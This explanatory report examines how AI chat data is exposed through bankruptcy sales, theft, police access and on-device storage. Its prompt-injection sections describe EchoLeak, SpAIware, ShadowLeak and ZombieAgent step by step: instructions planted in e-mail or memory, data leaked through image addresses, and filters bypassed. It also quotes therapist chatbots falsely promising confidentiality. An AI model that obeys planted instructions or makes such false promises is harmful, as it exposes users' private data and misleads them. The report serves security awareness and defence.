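Congress added a rule about personal data in 2005, after the online toy shop Toysmart failed. Toysmart had promised never to share its customers' details, then tried to sell them in 2000. The Federal Trade Commission sued, and the Disney subsidiary that owned most of Toysmart eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

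The rule applies if a company has told customers that it will not pass their identifying information to unrelated companies, and if that policy was in force on the day it filed for bankruptcy. The company can then sell the information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or a judge approves it. To approve it, the judge must hold a hearing after a consumer privacy ombudsman is appointed, weigh the circumstances, and find that nobody has shown the sale would break other laws.

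An ombudsman is an independent expert who tells the judge what privacy customers could lose or gain in a sale and how different terms could reduce the harm. The ombudsman cannot block the sale. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, asked for one in the Character.AI case on October 27. Three days later the judge encouraged the company to consider an appointment but did not require it, according to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) reports that the court later ordered one and the Trustee chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy specialist. Thompson must file reports before the company sells any assets, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

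The rule has two weaknesses for chatbot users. Many companies' privacy policies allow them to transfer data if they sell the business, so such a sale complies with the policy. A company that expects to fail could also rewrite its policy before filing for bankruptcy. The Trustee's office asked Character.AI to produce earlier versions of its policy and explain how it had told users about changes, according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026).

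The other weakness is the definition of identifying information, which Congress wrote with mailing lists in mind. It covers details such as e-mail addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, and other facts that would let someone identify or contact a known person. A confession to a chatbot may not clearly qualify if the text identifies nobody, although it could harm the user far more than the e-mail address stored with it.

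### What Character.AI had promised

The company argues that its privacy policy already allows the transfer. The states cite a sentence in the same policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The Trustee's office called the policy "ambiguous". The company can reasonably say that selling a whole business differs from selling a list, since the buyer will run the same service. But an ordinary user would hardly have understood that sentence to allow an auction.

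The chatbots had made much stronger promises. When consumer groups tested a "therapist" character, it replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Another reply, which the Trustee's office quoted to the court, promised that nothing would leave the conversation without the user's "explicit permission". A language model produces such sentences because they fit the role it is playing, and it has no control over the company's database, so a court might not treat them as part of the privacy policy. But the company chose to offer therapist characters, and some users had more reason to read the chatbot's reply than a legal document on another page.

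### The 23andMe precedent

The genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025 while holding the DNA data of about 15 million customers. Its co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, and a nonprofit, TTAM Research Institute, won the auction with a $305 million bid, nearly $50 million more than the drug company Regeneron had offered, and accepted new limits on using the data, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025). TTAM agreed to keep 23andMe's privacy policy and to let customers continue deleting their data. More than two dozen states had sued, arguing that each customer had to consent to a sale. A judge in Missouri approved the sale on June 27, 2025, without requiring that consent.

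His decision does not bind the court in Delaware, but it shows that a judge may allow the sale of very sensitive data without new consent if the buyer takes on the seller's obligations. It also suggests that public pressure works, since 23andMe's customers got better terms than the law guaranteed. By June, about 1.9 million of them had asked the company to delete their data.

Character.AI's users had weaker protection in the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16. Character.AI's representations about user consent and age checks expired at closing, and the buyer did not commit to any privacy rules afterwards. The contract also called for a court order that would allow the chats to be transferred without further consent and clear the buyer of liability for users' earlier interactions with the service, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without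 further consent*. The company's earlier template for the sale omitted all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia asked for, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

That was the $10 million deal, and the winning bid may have better terms. In its December announcement, Character.AI described the buyer as "committed to maintaining" its privacy standards. Users could rely on this commitment much more if the judge wrote it into the sale order, along with a right to delete their data and a ban on reselling the chats separately.

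A privacy promise protects users most while the company that made it is solvent and wants to keep its customers, because regulators can fine it for breaking the promise and users can leave. Once the company is bankrupt, users with claims over a broken promise must seek payment alongside its other creditors, and a court order may protect the new owner from those claims. Character.AI's users have until the sale closes to delete chats they don't want Smirks and Pangs to receive, but the company may still have copies in its backups.

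## Attacks that made assistants leak and thefts of stored chats

Someone with no court order or contract can get another person's chats by tricking the assistant into sending them out or by stealing them from wherever they are stored. Such incidents include demonstrations, in which researchers make an attack work in their own tests; accidental exposures, in which a company leaves data open and somebody finds it; and confirmed thefts, in which criminals have taken the data. Headlines tend to call all of them leaks or hacks.

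| Incident | Kind | People known to be affected |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory attack, 2024 | Demonstration | None beyond the tests |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Demonstration | None beyond the tests |
| ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent in ChatGPT | Demonstration | None beyond the tests |
| Whisper Leak, 2025 | Demonstration | None beyond the tests |
| Chat & Ask AI database, 2026 | Accidental exposure | Over 25 million, by the finder's account |
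| OpenClaw memory files, 2026 | Confirmed theft | One |
| Logins given away on Telegram, August 2026 | Confirmed theft | Users of 5,871 infected computers |

The most inventive attacks are all demonstrations. The confirmed thefts relied on ordinary malware.

### How outsiders hijack an assistant

A language model receives one stream of text containing the provider's instructions, the user's question and any e-mail or web page it has fetched. It cannot reliably distinguish the parts it should follow from the rest. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant will later read.

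It is dangerous for an assistant to combine access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A connected mailbox provides the first two, because it holds private messages and accepts mail from anyone.

An assistant can leak data even if it has no permission to send e-mail. When an app displays a picture from the internet, it requests the picture from a web address. If an attacker can make the assistant include private text in a picture address on the attacker's server, the app's request puts that text in the server's log.

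Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers largely fixed by checking that data could not be mistaken for a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that this fix does not work for assistants, because ordinary language has no fixed format to check against. For example, a landlord's e-mail that says "please send me the signed lease" is both information and an instruction.

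### EchoLeak, from an e-mail to a leak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security got Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of Copilot, to leak internal data by sending a single e-mail. They had to get past several of Microsoft's defenses.

The e-mail was worded as a routine business request to the employee who received it, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let it through. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to search the mailbox. Copilot then retrieved the e-mail along with internal material and followed the e-mail's instructions, which were to put the most sensitive details it could find into a web address in its answer and not to mention the e-mail.

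Microsoft removed outside links from Copilot's answers but overlooked one way of formatting them. An employee would have had to click the link, so the researchers used a picture, which the app loads without a click. Another safeguard blocked pictures from unapproved websites, but the researchers got around it with an approved Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. At most, the employee might have noticed a broken image.

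Security researchers call this a zero-click attack, but it works only if the victim uses Copilot and Copilot selects the attacker's e-mail from the rest of the mailbox.

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on June 11. It said customers did not need to do anything and that it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database listed it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

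EchoLeak has no known victim, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call it the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized" to take data from a working product. An earlier attack on the same product, Copilot, had also worked. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw, found in February 2024, that let a phishing e-mail make Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The victim had to click the link, a step that EchoLeak removed. Microsoft fixed the earlier flaw in July 2024.

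Microsoft's fixes closed the routes that Aim Security had used, but the model still processes instructions and information as the same kind of text. Microsoft has reportedly also let customers block Copilot from reading outside e-mail in some situations. This is a stronger defense, but Copilot then can't summarize a message from a client.

### The instruction that stayed in ChatGPT's memory

The EchoLeak e-mail could do harm only when Copilot retrieved it. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker could make ChatGPT keep leaking data by planting the instruction in its memory. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, on his blog Embrace the Red, explains how the attack worked in the Mac app.

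The user asked ChatGPT to look at a web page or document that contained the attacker's instructions. These instructions made ChatGPT save a memory telling it to add the user's messages and its own replies to the address of an invisible picture. Because ChatGPT consults its memories in new conversations, it sent every chat from then on to Rehberger's server. Deleting the original conversation would not have stopped the leak.

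OpenAI took 17 months to fix the flaw behind the picture trick, which Rehberger reported in April 2023. That December it began checking picture addresses before displaying the pictures, but only in the web version. The iPhone app stayed vulnerable, and the Mac and Android apps later launched with the same flaw. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false memories, but OpenAI closed the report, classing it as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. He sent a demonstration of the complete attack in June, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September.

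That fix stopped the pictures from carrying data out, but a web page could still plant a memory, and Rehberger advised users to check their saved memories for suspicious entries. Checking is harder now that ChatGPT shows a summary by default instead of the full list.

### Later demonstrations and how often they work

In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which browses the web to prepare long reports, while it was connected to Gmail. They sent an e-mail with instructions in invisible text. ChatGPT searched the inbox, then passed data to the attacker by visiting a web address from OpenAI's servers. The user's browser was not involved, so an employer monitoring the computer might have seen nothing. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the researchers reported success in all their repeated tests.

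In *ZombieAgent*, the security company Radware combined this approach with memory. A user shares a file with ChatGPT, which saves harmless-looking instructions from the file to its memory. ChatGPT then carries out the attacker's task before answering each later question. In the demonstration, the task was to leak data, and Radware got data out both through OpenAI's servers and through pictures. Rehberger had told OpenAI about both the picture route and the planting of memories by May 2024.

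The researchers measured ShadowLeak's 100% success rate on ChatGPT before OpenAI defended it against the attack. Gemini's e-mail leaks in the summer 2026 audit came from prompts that the testers typed into the user's own account. Neither result measures how often a defended assistant would obey a stranger's e-mail today.

Even a low success rate could be worrying, because sending e-mail costs almost nothing. If a provider's defenses stop 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends one person 300 differently worded messages has a 95% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At the same rate, sending one message to each of 100,000 people would produce about 1,000 leaks. Real attempts are not independent, since a provider that notices the first few can block the rest, but a persistent attacker's overall chance of success is still higher than the rate per message.

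### Malware that copies an assistant's memory

Criminals who have malware on a computer can steal data from it without tricking the assistant. Malware called an infostealer copies passwords, login tokens and files from the infected machine and sends them to the criminals.

OpenClaw is a free personal assistant that keeps its data on the user's computer. In January 2026, when it was still called ClawdBot, the cybercrime research firm Hudson Rock warned that it stored memories, user profiles and login tokens as unencrypted text. Hudson Rock's *ClawdBot* (2026) called these files a "honey pot" for common malware. Within three weeks, the company had found a case of malware compromising OpenClaw data. OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026) dates the case to February 16.

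The thief got the user's e-mail address, a token for connecting to the assistant, the private key that identified the user's device, and the memory files. The thief also got the assistant's instructions, which encouraged it to be "bold" about reading and organizing the user's material. Hudson Rock therefore thinks the memory files probably contained daily activity logs, private messages and calendar entries, though it did not publish them. The thief could have used the token to control the assistant remotely only if the user's computer accepted connections from the internet.

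In this confirmed theft, malware took one person's OpenClaw folder. The malware had no special module for OpenClaw and collected the folder in a general sweep for files likely to contain secrets. The AI-generated OECD entry describes the theft in terms that could suggest a wide campaign.

Hudson Rock predicted that malware developers would soon write such modules, and by August they had. Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026) describes one in Kynx, an infostealer that criminals rent by subscription. The module collects stored data from eight AI and programming tools, including the ChatGPT desktop app. Rubín reports in *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* that another infostealer adds AI tools to its list of targets almost every day. Many infostealers fetch that list from their operator, who can add a new assistant's folder without reinfecting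 anyone.

Over three months, Rubín's employer, the security company Gen Digital, detected two infostealers on the computers of tens of thousands of its customers. Both look for AI tools' data, but the detections do not show how much the malware took. Most of the targeted tools help programmers write code, and the tools' histories are more likely to contain source code and company passwords than a question about a lease.

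### Stolen logins

A thief who has a user's login can read the user's stored chats, however well the provider guards its servers. When a user signs in, the website gives the browser a session token so the user does not have to enter a password on every page. Anyone who copies a valid token can usually use the account without the password or the code sent to the user's phone.

On August 2, 2026, criminals posted a batch of stolen data free on the messaging service Telegram to attract paying customers. Okta, a company that sells login software, examined the data, which came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries.

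| Service | Computers with a token | Share of all computers | Tokens not yet expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4,144 | 71% | 9,213 of 9,829 |
| Microsoft | 1,753 | 30% | 1,763 of 2,491 |
| Anthropic | 404 | 7% | 164 of 561 |
| Character.AI | 34 | 0.6% | 31 of 38 |

ChatGPT is missing because OpenAI uses a different kind of token. Okta found 2,937 encrypted login tokens of that kind and says OpenAI issued most of them.

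Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related tokens, largely because it counts every Google login, including those of people who may never have opened Gemini. But a Google token may be worth more to a thief than a Claude token, since it can give access to the user's mail and files as well as the assistant. An unexpired token does not always work, because the provider may have canceled it or may notice a login from an unusual place.

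The Telegram batch was small. *Пароль більше не потрібен* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, reports that the security firm SpyCloud has recorded more than 130,000 infections since August with WardenStealer, an infostealer that takes login data for Claude and for OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Coker (2026) reports in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* that the security company Symantec warned in October about new versions of another infostealer, Aoki, that take keys and tokens for Claude and Gemini.

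A promising browser defense ties the login token to one device, so that a copy is useless elsewhere. Chrome has supported it on Windows since March 2026, but each website has to adopt it too. Until a site does, someone whose computer has been infected should use a clean device to sign out of every AI session, because changing the password may leave the stolen token working.

### The Chat & Ask AI database

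The largest known exposure of assistant chats involved Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that passes questions to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and shows the answers. The company behind it claims more than 50 million users, few of whom would have thought of it as holding their chats. An independent researcher who goes by Harry found that almost anyone could get into the app's stored data, including 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*.

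The app's developers had misconfigured Google Firebase, a service for storing app data, which let outsiders register as authorized users. The files contained complete chat histories with times, the name each person had given the chatbot and the model they had chosen. Some people had asked how to kill themselves painlessly. Harry copied and analyzed a sample of a million messages from 60,000 people. The totals are Harry's estimates, though 404 Media also saw e-mails that supported the account. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) covered the exposure on February 9.

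By message count, it was hundreds of times larger than DeepSeek's open database, which held more than a million log entries. Like that case, it is an exposure rather than a confirmed theft, because a researcher's access does not prove that criminals also got in. Perfect security on the servers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would not have prevented it, because the app kept its own copy of every conversation.

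### Guessing the topic of an encrypted chat

McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed in *Whisper Leak* that someone watching a network, such as its operator, could often guess the topic of a chat even though encryption hid the words. Both work at Microsoft, which announced the finding on November 7 (Microsoft, 2025).

Assistants send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it. The usual encryption scrambles each piece but barely changes its length:

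size of encrypted piece = size of original piece + a constant

An observer can record the sizes of the network packets that carry an assistant's replies and the time gaps between them. Replies on the same subject tend to produce similar patterns, which a classifier can learn to recognize.

McDonald and Bar Or wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They asked each of 28 models every version 100 times, with small changes in spacing, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They trained classifiers on most of the recordings and tested them on unseen wordings. On their measure, a perfect classifier would score 100% and random guessing about 50%.

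In the individual results, the best classifier scored more than 97% for 17 of the 28 models (the figure in the paper's summary is more than 98%). The scores were 98.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, 91.2% for Claude 3 Haiku and 84.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models are now old.

Nearly half of the recorded questions concerned money laundering, a far higher share than an internet provider would see. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated the results for one such chat among 10,000 others. For 17 models, they calculated that an observer could find 5 to 20% of the money-laundering chats with no false alarms.

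McDonald and Bar Or's data cannot support a claim that strong. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as one in 3,900, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated chats would produce about 2.6 false alarms. If there were one real case for every 10,000 unrelated chats, and the classifier found only a fifth of real cases, there could be 13 false alarms for every correct one. McDonald and Bar Or say these estimates should be read conservatively. But they tested only single questions, and a long conversation might reveal more.

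They tried three defenses:

| Defense | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five word fragments at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake pieces | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These results are for GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. Grouping fragments worked much better for most other models. Adding fake pieces doubles or triples the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or think random text probably makes the attack impractical for now, although a better classifier could change that.

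OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, followed by Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never replied. The published scores all predate the fixes.

An observer has to choose a topic and train a classifier for it in advance. This is practical for a government that wants to know who in the country is asking about a banned movement, but a husband who runs the home Wi-Fi could much more easily look at his wife's phone.

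### Evidence of state espionage

No confirmed case of a state hacking a provider or an assistant account to steal chats appears to be public. This is limited reassurance, because a competent intelligence service would try to leave no trace. It could also buy stolen logins from the same sellers criminals use, which would make the theft look like ordinary crime.

States are interested in AI companies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community to watch for threats among its own staff. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there. It also warned that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join. An employee with access to user data could take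 chats without breaking in.

Hackers aligned with China posed as a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to steal the logins of AI policy experts, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026). This is not evidence that the hackers read anyone's chats with an assistant.

The companies' defenses may not stop a determined state. Security reviews placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three on a five-level scale developed by the research organization RAND Corporation, and found their systems highly vulnerable to state hackers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*. In a security test in September 2026, the firm Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI and reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's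 Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026).

In the best-documented spying case that month, hackers linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service used Claude as a tool in a campaign against more than 20 government, diplomatic and defense organizations, according to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. They had also broken into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, to redirect travelers to servers the hackers controlled. Someone who controls a hotel's network could record the packet sizes that Whisper Leak requires, but nothing suggests that these hackers did so.

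### What criminals have done with stolen accounts and chats

So far, criminals seem to have wanted the computing time more than the conversations. *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (Arntz, 2026) describes a warning in which Anthropic told some Claude users that a thief had stolen login sessions with infostealers and used up what the customers had paid for. Anthropic signed the users out, removed their saved cards and refunded charges it identified as unauthorized.

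Businesses have lost much more. Okta mentions one organization that lost nearly $1 million, and an AI testing organization that lost $600,000 in credits after someone stole a key. Sellers also offer stolen subscriptions and credits at a discount. This trade is easy to run because a buyer can use any working account, whereas a blackmailer has to find someone with a secret and the money to protect it.

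In September 2026, Anthropic alleged that AI companies in China buy transcripts of people's chats with American models to train their own, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The alleged sellers run services that pass customers' questions on to the American models, and they save the conversations without telling those customers. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its account needs independent confirmation. A company that buys chats for training has little reason to care who wrote them, but the seller could also sell them to someone who does.

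Arntz and Rubín both warn that stolen AI data could help with fraud, and Rubín adds extortion. Neither describes a case in which a criminal blackmailed someone with a stolen chat. But exploiting stolen data is getting easier. In *Infostealer uses LLMs to compile dossiers on victims*, Sims (2026) reported in November that an infostealer called Volta-Autodoxer uses language models to sort through what it has stolen, from passwords to Uber Eats receipts, and compile a dossier on each victim. A chat history would be much more useful to such a program than a receipt.

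## Keeping data on the device: Google's location history and Microsoft Recall

If a record exists only on the user's own phone or computer, nobody can get it by hacking the provider, buying it or sending it a court order. This is the main argument for on-device processing, which means running the model or keeping its data on the user's machine. Google has tried on-device storage for location data, the kind of record that led police to Okello Chatrie.

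### How Google lost the ability to answer geofence warrants

In October 2018, about 592 million Google accounts, roughly a third of the total, had Location History turned on. Google kept these users' movements in one database, Sensorvault, and could not search only part of it, so each geofence warrant required a search of every account in it, according to Resch in *Beyond Geofence Warrants*. Google soon received thousands of these warrants a year, only 4% of them from federal agencies, according to beSpacific's *Google says geofence warrants make up one-quarter of all US demands* (2021).

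Some of the results were wrong. Resch describes how Arizona police arrested a warehouse worker, Jorge Molina, for murder because the data placed his account near a shooting. He spent six days in jail before investigators acknowledged that a more likely suspect was a man who had been using an old phone still logged in to Molina's accounts.

Google first resisted the warrants one by one. It told the Supreme Court that it had objected to more than 3,000 of them since 2022, and that in over 2,500 cases the police never replied. One warrant in Albuquerque would have covered over a thousand people attending a funeral at an Islamic center.

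On December 12, 2023, Google announced in *Updates to Location History and new controls coming soon to Maps* that it would move the data to users' phones. It also cut the default period before automatic deletion from 18 months to three for people turning the feature on for the first time. The announcement did not mention warrants. By July 2025 Google had moved or deleted all the location data on its servers, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for this data. The government's lawyers noted one exception, for data that Google had set aside in response to an earlier warrant or preservation request.

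Backup is optional, and Google says it encrypts the copies so that only the user can read them. If Google could read the backups, police could serve warrants for those instead, and the change would have achieved much less.

Users lost some convenience and, in some cases, their data. In 2024 Google renamed Location History to Timeline and announced the end of its web version, according to 9to5Google (2024). In March 2025 a fault deleted some people's histories. Those without a backup could not recover them, and one user lost 15 years of travel records, according to PhoneArena's *Google accidentally erases many users' Timeline data wiping out years of travel*. Google requires users to turn off automatic deletion before they can back up their history, so anyone who wants protection against losing their phone has to keep a growing record on it.

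Police still have other ways to get location data. They can demand a list of every phone that connected to a particular cell tower, or buy data collected for advertising. Google still collects some location data when Location History is off, according to *United States Supreme Court rules cellphone location data is protected* (McKenna, 2026). But Resch knows of no other company whose database was nearly as large as Sensorvault. Google's decision ended the most powerful version of the search a year before the Supreme Court ruled on it.

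### How far this works for chats

Google could move the data off its servers because it did not need them there to provide the service. A phone can work out where it is and draw a map of past trips by itself. But an assistant's model usually runs in a data center and has to process each message there.

A provider could avoid keeping the messages by storing the chat history and memory on the phone and encrypting any backup with the user's own keys. The phone would send the relevant passages with each new question, and the server would erase everything after replying.

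If ChatGPT had worked this way, investigators in the Maine case could not have learned from OpenAI in September who had typed a question about Sherlock Holmes in April. They could still ask a court to make the provider record a known user's future messages. A court can also suspend a company's routine deletion, as happened to OpenAI in the New York Times case, but the order in that case did not cover business customers whose prompts OpenAI never stored.

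An AI provider would have more to lose than Google did from keeping data on users' devices, because it may use stored chats to train models, choose ads and investigate misuse. But Pfefferkorn sees a lesson in the geofence episode for AI companies' lawyers, many of whom used to work at Google.

### Microsoft Recall

Recall, a feature of some Windows 11 computers, takes a screenshot every few seconds, extracts the text, and lets the user search for anything that has been on the screen. Its local record also includes window titles and how long each app was in use.

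If the woman who asked about her lease had Recall turned on, it could save screenshots of her question and ChatGPT's answer. The screenshots would remain even if she deleted the chat or used a temporary one. Recall skips private windows in supported browsers, so she could avoid the screenshots by using one.

In 2024 the researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that Recall kept its screenshots in an unencrypted database, and released a tool, TotalRecall, that could extract them. Microsoft postponed the feature that June and redesigned it. In *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), the company described four main changes:

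- Recall stays off unless the user turns it on.
- It encrypts each screenshot with a separate key, and a security chip in the computer protects the keys.
- It decrypts and searches the data inside an enclave, an area of memory that even an administrator's programs cannot read.
- The user has to unlock it with a face or fingerprint, and the permission expires after a while.

Microsoft also added a filter for passwords, card numbers and national ID numbers, but says only that it "helps reduce" how many of them Recall stores. Microsoft relaunched Recall in April 2025.

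In March 2026 Hagenah sent Microsoft a new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, which waits until the user unlocks Recall. The enclave then decrypts the requested material and passes it to an ordinary program for display. That program has little protection against other software in the same Windows account, so the tool can insert its own code there and request the contents of the database. The tool needs no administrator rights, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, confirmed the problem, according to daily.dev's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction*.

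Hagenah called the encryption sound and the enclave "rock solid", though he did not try to break either. Someone who stole a switched-off laptop would probably get nothing from Recall. But Hagenah reported that he could extract screenshots and some metadata without a face or fingerprint scan, which appears to conflict with Microsoft's statement that snapshots are available only after the user authenticates.

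Microsoft closed the case on April 3, saying the behavior "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". It had written in 2024 that the display program was outside the enclave and untrusted. Still, Recall may give malware in a user's account months of earlier activity. Such malware can take screenshots even without Recall, but it can normally capture only what appears after it arrives.

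### OpenAI's Computer History

Computer History, the ChatGPT feature that logs clicks and typing on a Mac, also records some of the text on the screen, but not masked passwords. In one test, two hours of ordinary use produced about 3,500 events, or one every two seconds, according to Kaspersky's *Dear diary*.

ChatGPT keeps these events on the Mac for up to 48 hours, in a store that other apps cannot open without permission. OpenAI's servers turn the events into summaries, which ChatGPT saves in the unencrypted memory files that other apps can open. The summaries are less protected than the raw events, even though they are shorter and much easier for a thief to understand.

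| | Google Timeline | Microsoft Recall | OpenAI Computer History |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Places and routes | Screenshots and the text in them | Clicks, typing, app switches and on-screen text |
| Where the record is | Phone, with an optional encrypted backup | PC | Mac, but OpenAI's servers process the events |
| Extra protection on the device | None known beyond the phone's own | Encryption, an enclave, and a face or fingerprint check | None for the summaries |
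| How long it lasts | Three months by default for new users | The user sets a limit | Up to 48 hours for events; no such limit for summaries |

When ChatGPT uses a summary to answer a question, OpenAI stores the summary under the same rules as the rest of the chat. The Next Web reports that OpenAI may then use the chat for training, depending on the user's settings. Police with a warrant for the account could also obtain the summary. OpenAI's earlier version, Chronicle, took screenshots and sent them to OpenAI's servers for processing.

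Computer History can also copy messages that other people send the user. If a friend sends a message that disappears after an hour, a summary of it may stay on the Mac, and the friend has no way of knowing. OpenAI advises against using the feature with communication apps unless everyone involved has agreed.

### Police searches of phones and computers

In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court decided that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. They can search the person's wallet without one, but the Court reasoned that a phone can hold years of photographs, messages and other records. The Congressional Research Service's *Geofence and Keyword Searches* (2026) quotes the Court's remark that a person's private life "can be reconstructed through a thousand photographs". Police do not need a warrant if the owner consents, as the suspect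 in the windshield case did, or in some emergencies.

Police with a warrant to search a phone may still be unable to unlock it. *Android pattern of life* (Fortuna, 2026) reports that each time an Android phone starts, its most revealing usage data stays encrypted until the owner unlocks it. Police may therefore recover much less from a phone that is off when they seize it, or that its owner has restarted but not yet unlocked. American courts disagree about whether police can force a suspect to unlock a device with a fingerprint.

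Once investigators can get into a device, forensic software can find the chats. Magnet Forensics' *Forensic analysis of ChatGPT* is a training session for police on the files that the ChatGPT app leaves on iPhones and Android phones. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (Shahid and Imteaj, 2025) reports recovering traces of chat history from a PC. But an app's design can make this harder. The software described in IRFlow's *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts* reads the histories of many AI tools but cannot decrypt the chat files in newer versions of ChatGPT for Mac.

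People who run a model entirely on their own computer may leave just as much behind. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) installed three popular programs for running models locally, Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, on clean Windows and Linux machines. Murtuza recovered users' prompts as readable text, along with logs of which models they had used. The paper assumes that the suspect had not encrypted the whole disk. Full-disk encryption would make the same search much harder if police seize the computer while it is off.

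### Spyware, thieves and partners

Spyware defeats most of these protections because it can read whatever the phone decrypts for its owner. A government that buys spyware can target an exile or a journalist, but it has to infect each device separately and risks discovery each time, so it could not easily search ten million people's chats this way. Criminals work at a larger scale with infostealers, which already collect AI tools' files from infected computers.

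A partner can be harder to keep out than either. Kaspersky estimates that a family member at an unlocked Mac could read the Computer History summaries in five minutes, and advises people who live with a controlling person to limit the feature or turn it off. Recall's fingerprint check offers more protection, but Microsoft lets users fall back on a PIN after setup, so a husband who knows his wife's PIN might be able to search months of her activity for the word "lawyer".

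### Models that run on a phone or laptop

Storing chats locally does not keep them from the provider if its model still has to read them. To avoid that, the model must run on the device too, which is mainly a question of memory:

memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. Developers can round them off, a technique called quantization, so that each takes fewer bits.

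| Size of model | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 6 GB | 1.5 GB |
| 20 billion parameters | 40 GB | 10 GB |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

A recent phone can run a model of the first size. Apple's on-device model had about 3 billion parameters in 2025, and Google puts a small model called Gemini Nano on its Pixel phones. A good laptop can run a model of the second size, such as gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for download in August 2025 and designed to fit in 16 GB of memory. The third size, typical of the largest downloadable models, needs a powerful server.

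Murtuza says ordinary computers can run models at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, but a laptop that can run gpt-oss-20b does better than that. Small models still know fewer facts than the best hosted ones and make more mistakes on long or difficult tasks. Heavy rounding reduces their accuracy further. A small model could probably explain to the woman with the lease what an early-termination clause means, but it would be more likely than the best hosted models to get her state's law wrong.

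She might then let the assistant search the web, which would send part of her question to a search company. Connectors to mail or files in the cloud also send data out, and a backup may copy the chats to someone else's server. Some products switch between local and remote models. According to Axios, Apple Intelligence handles what it can on the device and sends harder requests to Apple's servers, but Apple's privacy protections there do not cover requests the user passes to ChatGPT. A user can test a supposedly local assistant by turning off the internet connection, although an assistant that works offline may still upload data later.

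### Whom local storage stops

The table assumes that both the model and the records stay on the device, with no readable backup elsewhere.

| Who wants the chats | What they can no longer do | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Police without a suspect | Ask a provider who typed a phrase | Use other evidence to find a suspect |
| Police with a suspect | Get the chats from the provider | Search the device by consent or warrant |
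| Opponents in a lawsuit | Demand the chats from the provider | Demand them from the user |
| Advertisers and data brokers | Use or buy the provider's records | Collect data through other apps and extensions |
| Intelligence services | Collect many users' chats at once from a provider | Put spyware on chosen devices |
| Thieves | Steal everyone's chats in one break-in | Infect many computers with malware |
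| A partner or relative | Read the chats by logging in to the account elsewhere | Read them on the unlocked device |

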